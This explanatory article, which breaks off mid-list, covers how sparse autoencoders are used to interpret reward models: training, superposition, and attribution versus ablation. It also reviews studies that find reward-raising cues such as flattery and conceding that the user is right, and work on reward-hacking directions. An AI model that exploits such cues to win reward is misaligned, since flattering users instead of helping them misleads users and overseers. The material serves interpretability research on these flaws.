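# Sparse Autoencoder Features and Human-Named Concepts in Reward Models

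## What are reward models, learned features and named concepts?

A reward model is a language model that takes in a user's prompt and a candidate answer and outputs a number instead of text. This number, called the reward, predicts how much people would like the answer compared with others. Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. If the reward model gives extra points for flattery or bullet points, the chatbot can learn to use them more, and nobody can tell from the score alone what raised it.

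Researchers have therefore begun to look inside reward models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate parts called features. A person or another language model reads texts in which a feature is active and gives it a short name, such as "refusal" or "flattery". These names make the method appealing because an auditor could use them to see what a reward model rewards, but they are also its weak point because the autoencoder is trained without them.

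### Building and training a reward model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces an activation, a list of numbers (a vector) often several thousand entries long. In an ordinary language model, a final layer turns the last activation into a probability for every possible next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes making a reward model by removing that final layer and training the network to output one number instead.

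The replacement layer, or reward head, is tiny. In the usual design it takes only the activation h at the last token of the answer and computes

r(x, y) = w_r · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, w_r is a vector of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. Anything the network computes about an answer can affect the reward only through this weighted sum, so Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the insides of reward models, uses w_r as the axis for every measurement. Nadaf examined two reward models. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, w_r has 4,096 entries. ArmoRM has 19 heads for 19 objectives and mixes them differently for each prompt, so it has no single reward direction.

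Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. These contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group about 70% of the time.

To get from noisy choices to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. With strength written as exp(r), the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

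P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁). Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap of 1.4 corresponds to an 80% chance that people prefer the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.22. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.62, and training would push the two scores towards reversing their order.

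The formula is a modelling choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by assuming that each answer has a true reward, which the person choosing perceives with random noise that follows a Gumbel distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that Gaussian noise gives a slightly different curve. They also note that estimating separate scores for N items takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, while a preference dataset typically has only about N/2, because each answer is compared with just one other. Reward models address this shortage by computing the score from a numerical representation of the text, so that what the network learns from one answer carries over to answers with similar representations. The scores therefore depend heavily on which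 properties the representation encodes.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists other reward model designs, including models that predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct, models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning, and ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. Most preference tuning uses Bradley-Terry reward models.

### Only differences between answers count

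The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the model's prediction at 80%. OpenAI used this freedom to shift InstructGPT's reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. Zeng and colleagues note that the data don't determine a unique reward function until someone fixes the reward of one reference answer.

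*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that a reward function can be shifted by a different amount f(x) for each prompt x without changing its preference probabilities. The shift also leaves the best chatbot unchanged under the usual form of RLHF, which penalises drift from the starting model. Differences in reward are therefore meaningful only between responses to the same prompt, such as two poems written for one request. A reward of 5 for a poem and 2 for an answer about taxes does not mean that the poem is better.

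Sun, Shen and Ton go further and argue that any transformation of the reward will do if it keeps the order of the answers. This holds for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for RLHF with a drift penalty. In that case, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every gap between rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order of the answers.

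Since the head is linear, the constant b cancels and the reward gap between two answers equals w_r · (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are their final activations. Anything present to the same degree in both activations also cancels. A feature that tracks the topic of the question can therefore be strongly active and point directly along w_r without affecting which answer gets the higher reward.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

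Reading an activation one neuron at a time, the simplest approach, rarely works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean property.

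Their explanation is superposition, which means that a network can store more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. They trained toy networks to represent five properties in two dimensions and varied how often each property occurred.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) includes a smaller case, with three colours in two dimensions. For example, red could be at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), at equal angles. When only red is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, so a network that sets negative values to zero recovers red exactly. When red and green occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both come out at half strength. The scheme therefore loses little accuracy as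 long as properties seldom occur together. However, the first neuron rises with red and falls with green and blue, so it can't be named after one colour.

This picture rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode properties as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the activation h is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some properties are approximately linear, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. It also warns that directions can drift between layers and are seldom perfectly at right angles.

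Critics doubt that the linear representation hypothesis is a single testable hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a claim that a model represents a property linearly is well defined only for a specific model, place in the model, definition of the property and evaluation dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

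The difference between the weak and strong forms matters in practice for reward models. Someone who wants one direction for politeness needs only the weak form to hold, and only for politeness. A sparse autoencoder depends on something much closer to the strong form, because it can rebuild an activation only by adding up fixed directions.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code. The classic use is compression, with a code much shorter than the input. A sparse autoencoder usually has a code much longer than the input, but only a few entries can be nonzero at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition in *Position*, which is that a dataset may span a vast number of concepts while any one sentence contains very few.

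For an activation x (from here on x is an activation, no longer a prompt), the SAE computes

encoding: z = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc )

decoding: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation strength of one feature. Row i of W_enc is the encoder direction of feature i, which determines when the feature fires. Column i of W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation x̂ when it fires. The b terms are learned offsets. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activation strengths multiplied by λ, a constant the developer sets.

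Take a two-dimensional activation x = (3, 1) and an SAE with three features. Let the encoder directions be (1, −0.5), (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), with encoder offsets 0, 0 and −1.5 and the other offsets zero. Encoding gives

- feature 1: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5
- feature 2: −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, which ReLU sets to 0
- feature 3: 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5

Let the decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Decoding gives 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 0.4). The rebuilt activation differs from the original by (0.2, 0.6), a squared error of 0.40. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.30, so the total loss is 0.70. Two features are active. The average number of active features over many activations is L0, the standard measure of sparsity.

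SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. The L1 version described above uses a penalty that also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and zeroes all but the K largest activations, so the developer sets the sparsity directly. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is on and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Every design trades some accuracy for sparsity. In the example above, a TopK SAE with K = 1 would keep only feature 1, rebuild the vector as (2.5, 0) and raise the squared error from 0.40 to 1.25.

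### Training an SAE on the reward model or borrowing one

An SAE is trained on the activations of a particular model at a particular layer. One option for a reward model is to train the SAE on the reward model's own activations, as Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) did in *SAFER*. They took activations from three quarters of the way through the network and used a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. Safety data were too scarce to train on alone, so they first trained the SAE on 100 million tokens of general web text and then fine-tuned it on preference data.

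Reusing an SAE trained on the base model, the language model from which the reward model was made, takes less compute than training a new one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteerRM* for six reward models built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using a public set of SAEs for that base model. The SAEs reconstructed activations well in layers 0 to 9, but beyond layer 9 the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude, probably because reward training had changed the later layers most.

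That limit matters because the reward seems to form mostly after the layers where a borrowed SAE is most faithful. In the Skywork model, which has the same 32-layer base, Nadaf found that the gap between preferred and dispreferred answers, measured along w_r, reached half its final size only about nine tenths of the way through the network. A borrowed SAE can still be useful for surface properties such as formatting, which the *SteerRM* team located mostly in layers 1 to 3.

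Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took a hybrid approach in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained an SAE on a language model, then built its frozen encoder into the reward model.

### Features, labels and concepts

"The flattery feature" can refer to several things, including two vectors inside the SAE, the encoder direction and the decoder direction, which may differ. In the worked example, feature 1 has the encoder direction (1, −0.5) and the decoder direction (1, 0). Activity along the second axis suppresses the feature, although the feature adds nothing along that axis. A researcher who uses the feature as a detector relies on the encoder direction, but needs the decoder direction to work out what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation, and from there to the reward.

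A feature's label is a description that a person or a language model attaches to it after training. Peng and colleagues treat labeling as a separate challenge from training the SAE, and a label can fit loosely. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) associates one feature with procedural and evaluative language because it activates on tokens such as "think", "formula" and "must". The feature also activates on common function words, so the paper calls this interpretation suggestive.

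The concept is the property that the label is supposed to name. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and specify it with a natural-language description. They define a feature as a numerical value that represents part of the input, and an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

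A feature that fires only on flattery, but on just a third of it, would not meet that definition, because a text may contain flattery even when the feature doesn't fire. The feature would still look perfect to anyone who read only the texts where it fires most strongly.

A concept can also have its own vector, called a concept direction, which researchers can compute without an SAE from labelled or contrasting texts, such as flattering and plain answers. Nadaf's library includes directions for confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness. A concept direction and a decoder direction for the same layer have the same number of entries, so they are easy to compare. However, researchers choose the concept before computing a concept direction, whereas they can name a decoder direction only after the SAE has learned it.

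Nothing in SAE training makes learned features match named concepts. Swapping the labels of features 1 and 3 in the worked example leaves the loss at 0.70. The loss also doesn't depend on the reward, because it weights errors equally in every direction. If the reward head in that example were w_r = (0, 1) with no offset, the true activation would receive a reward of 1.0 and the reconstructed one 0.4.

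Sparse codes often yield features that people recognise. A plausible reason is that, if most texts contain only a few of the things people have words for, a code with few active entries may represent those same things. It may also represent something else that is just as compact. One concept can spread over several narrow features, and a feature with a general name can fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. SAE training optimises for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so any agreement with human concepts is a by-product. The central question about named features in reward models is how far that agreement can be trusted.

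## How can a feature's influence on the reward be measured?

A label such as "flattery" is useful to an auditor only if the feature behind it affects the reward. Researchers estimate that effect from the model's weights, from the answers in which the feature is active, or by changing the feature and recomputing the reward. These methods can give widely different results, so a claim that a reward model "rewards flattery" depends on which one was used.

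### The reward as a sum over features

The weight-based measure follows from the linear reward head. Suppose an SAE works on h, the final activation that enters the head. Let z_i be the activation strength of feature i, d_i its decoder direction and e the reconstruction error. Then

h = Σ z_i d_i + b_dec + e

Substituting this into r = w_r · h + b gives

r = Σ z_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · b_dec + b + w_r · e

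The two middle terms are the same for every answer, so together they form a constant. Dropping the last term leaves the approximation in Nadaf's library, r ≈ Σ z_i (w_r · d_i) + constant. Each feature contributes its activation strength multiplied by its reward alignment, w_r · d_i. The alignment depends only on weights, so a researcher can compute it for every feature without running the model on any text.

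For example, let w_r = (1, 0.5, 1) with all offsets zero. A "medical topic" feature has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so its alignment is 1.0. A "flattery" feature has the decoder direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), so its alignment is 0.5. Two answers to a medical question have the final activations (3.4, 1.2, −0.3) and (1.8, 2.4, 0.3), and their rewards break down as follows.

| | Medical topic | Flattery | Sum over features | Error term | Reward |
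|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| Plain answer | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 3.0 | +0.3 | 3.3 |
| Gap | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

To explain why one answer scored higher than another, an auditor has to multiply each feature's alignment by the difference in its activation strength between the two answers. Ranking features by alignment alone would put the topic feature first, even though it cancels out of the reward gap.

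The error term is less than 1% of each activation's squared length, but it cuts the gap from 1.0 to 0.4. It arises because neither decoder direction has a component along the third axis, so the SAE misses whatever the model stores there. Because reconstruction alone can shift rewards, Sun and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs to see which better preserved their reward models' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues avoid the error term by feeding the feature strengths directly into the reward head.

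These models also normalise the activation just before the head, dividing it by its overall size, which depends on all the features together. Nadaf treats this step as part of w_r, so the sum is exact only if the size is fixed. If the step divided the flattering answer's activation by 1 and the plain answer's by 1.25, the topic feature would contribute 3.0 to the first answer's reward and 2.4 to the second's, so its contributions would no longer cancel. Training the SAE on the normalised activations avoids this problem.

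### Why earlier layers need a gradient

A feature's activation at an earlier layer has to pass through the rest of the network before it reaches the reward head. Each later layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so the feature's vector can reach the head unchanged. The alignment w_r · d_i measures only this direct route and leaves out everything that later layers compute from the feature.

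Suppose an early activation has two entries, s and t, and w_r = (1, 0). A later layer adds 2 · ReLU(t − 1) to the first entry, so the reward is s + 2 · ReLU(t − 1). A feature with decoder direction (0, 1) has zero alignment with w_r, but if it is active at strength 3 and nothing else contributes to t, it adds 4 to the reward.

The gradient gives the rate at which the reward changes with each entry of the activation. Its dot product with d_i is the reward's sensitivity to feature i. In the example, this sensitivity is 2 when t is above 1 and 0 when t is below 1. The gradient therefore replaces w_r, but it has to be computed separately for each text. It also works for features at earlier tokens, which can affect the last token through attention.

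In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures in a language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their weight vector came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects true statements from activations at layer 20. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in both top-100 lists.

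They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only on probe alignment changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Choosing the probe's top features by activation strength as well as alignment nearly tripled their effect, from 6.1% to 17.6%. A probe is a weaker guide than a reward head, because the model never uses the probe to produce its output. Still, the experiment shows that alignment at a middle layer may reveal little about what later layers do.

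### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

A researcher can also ignore the weights and ask whether a feature is more active in the answers that people chose. Shi and colleagues add up each feature's activation over all chosen answers (A⁺) and all rejected answers (A⁻), using the last token of each sentence, and compute

s_i = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

C is the average of A⁺ + A⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. With C = 100, a feature with A⁺ = 800 and A⁻ = 200 scores 0.55, while a feature that fires once, at strength 3 in a chosen answer, scores 0.03.

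Their top-ranked feature, number 1472, scored 0.59. GPT-4o, which they used to interpret features, described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Taken literally, this would mean that the safer answers contain more harmful content. The feature may instead respond to the topic of harm, which refusals also mention, but the score isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

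The score s_i also cannot show that the reward model uses the feature, because its formula does not include the reward head. Reversing the sign of w_r would make the model prefer the opposite answers but leave every s_i unchanged. A feature can also score well because it occurs alongside something else that matters. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* compared 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and the features that separated them mostly tracked whether the solution was complete.

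The choice of answer pairs can determine the result. *HARVE* (2026), a method for making reward models harder to exploit, estimates a direction for reward hacking by subtracting the activations of good answers from those of answers written to exploit the model. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine of this direction with w_r averaged −0.09 when the estimate used all pairs and +0.29 when it used only pairs that fooled the model. If "fooled" means that the exploiting answer got the higher reward, the positive sign is guaranteed, because the reward gap in each selected pair, w_r · (h_hacked − h_good), is positive, and so is the average.

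Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data on activations and outputs can't determine the effect of pushing an activation in a direction in which it never varied. For example, if two features always rise and fall together in the observed texts, a model that uses only the first produces the same data as a model that uses only the second. Yet switching off the first feature would change the output of only one of the models.

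They tested this on language models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. In one case, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. When removing a single feature had some effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe probably did poorly in part because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

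### Switching features off

Ablation tests influence directly. At the chosen layer, the researcher subtracts z_i d_i from the activation at every token, runs the rest of the network and compares the new reward with the old one. Subtracting only this vector leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so the error doesn't contribute to the change in reward. At the last layer, apart from the effect of normalisation, ablation lowers the reward by exactly z_i (w_r · d_i), and the two measures agree. At earlier layers they can differ, because later layers respond to the change.

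Ablating features one at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose the reward is 1 if either of two features is active and 0 otherwise. When both are active, removing either one alone doesn't change the reward, so single ablations would show no influence for either feature, even though removing both lowers the reward to 0.

It is also slow, since every feature needs its own run on every text. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For SAE features in a reward model, it works like this:

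1. Run an answer through the model and compute the strength z of every feature at every token.
2. Put the SAE's reconstruction back into the network together with its error. As *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) explains, this leaves the output unchanged while letting gradients pass through the features.
3. Run one backward pass from the reward. This gives g, the rate at which the reward changes with each feature's strength at each token.
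4. Choose a replacement strength z′, which is zero to imitate ablation or the feature's strength in another text to imitate a swap.
5. Multiply g by z′ − z and add up the results over tokens. This is the feature's estimated effect on that answer.
6. Average over many answers, rank the features and ablate the top ones for real.

The estimates take two forward passes and one backward pass when a second text is used for comparison, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a preference model based on GPT-J, used the method to narrow about 32,000 features to 300 before ablating each one.

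The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the change, which is often false. In the earlier example, the gradient at t = 3 is 2, so attribution patching predicts that removing the feature will lower the reward by 6. The true drop is 4, because the gradient falls to zero once t is below 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the way from 3 to 0, and with four evenly spaced points it estimates a drop of 4.5. If the feature starts at strength 0.8, the gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change from raising the strength to 3, although the reward would increase by 4.

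*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading part of attribution patching's error grows with the square of the change in activation, so doubling the change quadruples it. For the five most influential attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 20% of the range of true effects on a task about who receives an object, and 53% on factual recall. For single SAE features in GPT-2 Small, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or better. The difference is probably because patching one feature usually makes a much smaller change than patching an attention head's whole output. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that a few components can account for most of the error. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total, so measuring a few effects exactly can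 remove much of the error.

### The test on two reward models

Nadaf compared a weight-based measure with intervention in the Skywork model and ArmoRM, using the models' own components instead of SAE features. Each of the 32 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately, so there are 64 components. They all add their outputs to the residual stream, so the reward splits into a sum over components just as it does over features. Each component's share is its output at the last token multiplied by w_r. Nadaf calls this share the component's attribution, which is different from attribution patching, a method that uses gradients.

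For the intervention, Nadaf replaced one component's output on the answer people preferred with its output on the answer they rejected, and measured how the reward changed. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of these patching effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the components are in the same order on both measures, and −1 that the orders are reversed.

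| Type of answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution failed to predict the patching effects. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers had the largest attributions, with 5.60 reward units for the last one, but the first two MLPs had the largest patching effects, at 30.31 and 11.53.

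The components' positions explain much of this. Late layers write their output just before the head, so whatever they add along w_r goes almost directly into the reward. Early layers mostly write information for other layers to use, and little of it needs to point along w_r. But replacing an early output changes the input to everything after it. The effect of 30.31 is several times the average reward gap of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs, which suggests that the swap disrupted the model's processing as well as transferring a difference in quality.

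Nadaf attributes the near-zero patching effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the lost output. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, since only the normalisation and the head come after it. The cause may be how the library handles answers of different lengths. It replaces outputs position by position up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token, the only one the head uses, keeps its original output. A swap in the last MLP then has no effect, while a swap in an early layer can still reach the last token through attention. Some of the measured disagreement could therefore come from the patching procedure.

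The evidence is also limited because each correlation comes from a single preference pair, probably because patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses the average of its 19 objective directions as w_r. The result is a good reason to check attributions by intervention, but it doesn't establish how often attributions are misleading.

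It provides even less information about SAE features. Nadaf lists the decomposition over features as a high-priority experiment still to be run, and no published study appears to have done so as of November 2026. Related work has used other methods. For example, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) selects features by how much their activation rises when someone rewords or tampers with a text, then suppresses them.

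Nadaf proposes to test whether a few features have much larger alignments than the rest, and whether a small set of features can account for most of the variation in reward on new answers. The second test would be more informative if applied to reward gaps between answers to the same prompt. It would need an SAE that is accurate near the end of the network, where w_r · d_i comes closest to a feature's real effect, so a borrowed SAE would not be suitable. Nadaf estimates that training a new one takes 8 to 24 hours per layer on one high-end graphics processor.

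## What have autoencoders trained on reward models found?

Early work looked for signs of the reward inside chatbots. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tuned small language models with RLHF and asked how well the models' activations reflected the feedback. They knew the correct answer in advance because the reward in their main experiment was a formula, not a trained network. The formula added up people's sentiment ratings of individual words, from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), divided the sum by 5, and limited the result to between −10 and +10.

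They tuned three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews. They then trained SAEs on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most, and fitted a probe to the SAE output to predict each word's rating. The probe ranked words poorly. Its best result was on Pythia-160m, where the Kendall correlation between predicted and true ratings was 0.093, so it put two words in the right order about 55% of the time. The same probe gave the right sign to 82% of positive words and 91% of negative ones. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two tests used different words.

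When the feedback was simply good or bad, the probes were at least 99.8% accurate. But they only had to separate texts that another language model had rewritten to be more or less harmful, and a probe on a model that had never received feedback could probably do that too.

GPT-4 also described the SAE features and picked out those relevant to the sentiment task. Ablating them lowered the average reward of Pythia-160m's continuations from 1.95 to 1.69 but left GPT-Neo-125m's at 1.43. The ablated models were compared with the intact ones. Ablating the same number of random features might also have lowered the reward, so the drop is weak evidence that GPT-4 chose the right ones.

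A forum post from earlier in the project shows how the choice of texts can distort the names given to features. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 50 features of a tuned model, and 21 of the descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films. So did 13 of 50 descriptions for the same model before tuning, a share they thought highly improbable for a general-purpose model. They suspected that the sample of texts was the cause. If every text is a film review, a feature for negative opinions looks the same as a feature for negative opinions about films.

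### Phrases that raise or lower the reward

Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann studied a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The model was based on GPT-J and trained on HH, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. They trained Gated SAEs with about 32,000 features each on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH data.

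To find the features that mattered for the reward, they took the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest reward gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. They then narrowed the list of features using attribution patching and ablation, as described earlier. For the most interesting features, Riggs wrote short answers with and without the relevant phrase and checked how much of the reward difference disappeared when the features were turned off.

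| Content of the answer | Effect on reward | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | Reward rose wherever the feature was active, but a gap remained |
| Repeating earlier text | Lowers it | Two features closed most of the gap in one example, but not on average |
| URLs | Lowers it | Five features did not close the gap |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | Reward fell to the level of the plain answer in only two of the variants |
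| Conceding that the user is right | Raises it | Three features removed part of the gain |

The "I don't know" feature, number 11612 in layer 12, fires mainly on "know" after "I don't". In one pair, it was active only in the answer people preferred, yet removing it raised that answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. In a test Riggs wrote, "I don't know" got a reward of −7.19, lower than the rewards for the irrelevant sentence "Paris is the capital of France." and a joke about the user's mother. Part of the difference came from punctuation, which raised the reward by itself.

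The features that raise the reward are more worrying for anyone training a chatbot, because they suggest ways to score well without answering better. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also increased the reward, both for that question and for questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Ablations show that the features contribute to this effect, which matters to an auditor looking for flattery or excessive agreement.

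They don't account for all of it. Each phrase involved a family of related features. URLs had several, including one for "://" after "https" and another for the slash after ".com". "Thank you. No problem!" had four, one of which fired on the punctuation after "Thank you". The family for repeated text included one feature for the text itself and another for the punctuation after it. The cosine between these two was only 0.14, but that is about nine times the typical size for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

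Riggs suspected that the SAE had split one concept into several features, so ablating one or two of them would leave the others active. The reconstruction error or other differences between the test answers could also explain the missing part of the effect.

Some features that fired on the names of famous people and films had looked important for the reward, but Riggs could not use them to write answers that scored higher. Riggs thought they might belong to a family of features for items in a list. If so, the obvious name, based on the texts they fired on, was wrong, and Riggs exposed the mistake by writing new texts.

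The SAEs for later layers had features that were harder to interpret, and their reconstructions were less accurate for a given number of active features. In layer 20, the reconstructions missed a large share of the variation. Riggs suggested that late activations in a reward model may not be sparse sums of features. That would be a serious problem, since Nadaf found in a different reward model that most of the reward gap appears only near the end of the network.

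The list of phrases is also a biased sample of what the model rewards. Pairs with the largest gaps probably overrepresent crude, strong cues, and Riggs picked out features that looked interesting. Many other features seemed to track aspects of helpfulness, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar, but the study covers them only briefly.

### Are the features superficial, or is the model?

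Readers of the study objected that the features looked very superficial. A penalty on URLs, for example, is a poor proxy for human preferences, because a useful answer may well contain a link. One reader asked whether the SAE, which can represent only simple linear features, was missing more complex computations that correct the reward model's crude rules.

Riggs blamed the reward model, calling it "just very dumb". The model was small and didn't separate chosen from rejected answers very well, and the HH data were inconsistent. Riggs would have been very surprised to find the same problems in a reward model used for ChatGPT.

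Another reader counted how often two of the phrases occurred in the HH training data.

| Text | Pairs with it only in the preferred answer | Pairs with it only in the dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

The answer with a URL is the worse one in 83% of the pairs in the first row, while the answer with "I don't know" is the worse one in only 58% of the pairs in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with no other information about the answers would fit the data best with a reward penalty of ln(940/199) = 1.55 for a URL and ln(230/165) = 0.33 for "I don't know".

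The URL penalty therefore has an obvious source in the data. The change of 1.2 from ablating the "I don't know" feature is much larger than 0.33, but it comes from an answer on which the feature had one of its largest effects. The feature also fires weakly on other words such as "say", so it may respond to evasive answers in general, and a count of one exact phrase would miss those.

A better experiment would test the reward model on the 199 pairs where people preferred the answer with the URL, which the simple rule gets wrong. If the model scores those pairs correctly, either the feature is less active in them or something else outweighs it. If the model scores them wrongly, it is as crude as it looks. Riggs and Brinkmann did not report this test.

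The same reader pointed out that the test answers might be unlike anything in the training data, in which case they would show how the model handles strange inputs rather than how it judges normal ones. Riggs agreed that this probably explained the result for "Thank you. No problem!", which the assistant in HH probably never says. This explanation is only a partial defence of the reward model, because RLHF pushes a chatbot towards whatever scores well, including answers nobody would have written for a dataset.

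Newer evidence suggests that stronger reward models still have the problem. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained SAEs on four reward models, including two Skywork models with top results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Rewording the answers without changing their substance could reverse the preferences of all four. The experiments began with pairs that the models had judged correctly, so weak overall performance can't explain the reversals. The Skywork models could have features as crude as the URL penalty despite their better benchmark scores, though these experiments don't show that they do.

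### Safety features and the contrast score

Shi and colleagues had a narrower aim in *SAFER*, which they posted in July 2025 and last revised in January 2026. They wanted to find the features related to safety and use them to clean the training data. They built reward models from Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained them on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, and trained an SAE on the activations. Then they proceeded as follows:

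1. Compute the contrast score s_i, introduced earlier, for every feature. It is positive for features that are more active in chosen answers and negative for those more active in rejected ones.
2. Take the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, and have GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety from 1 to 5.
3. Keep the features rated 5. There were 32.
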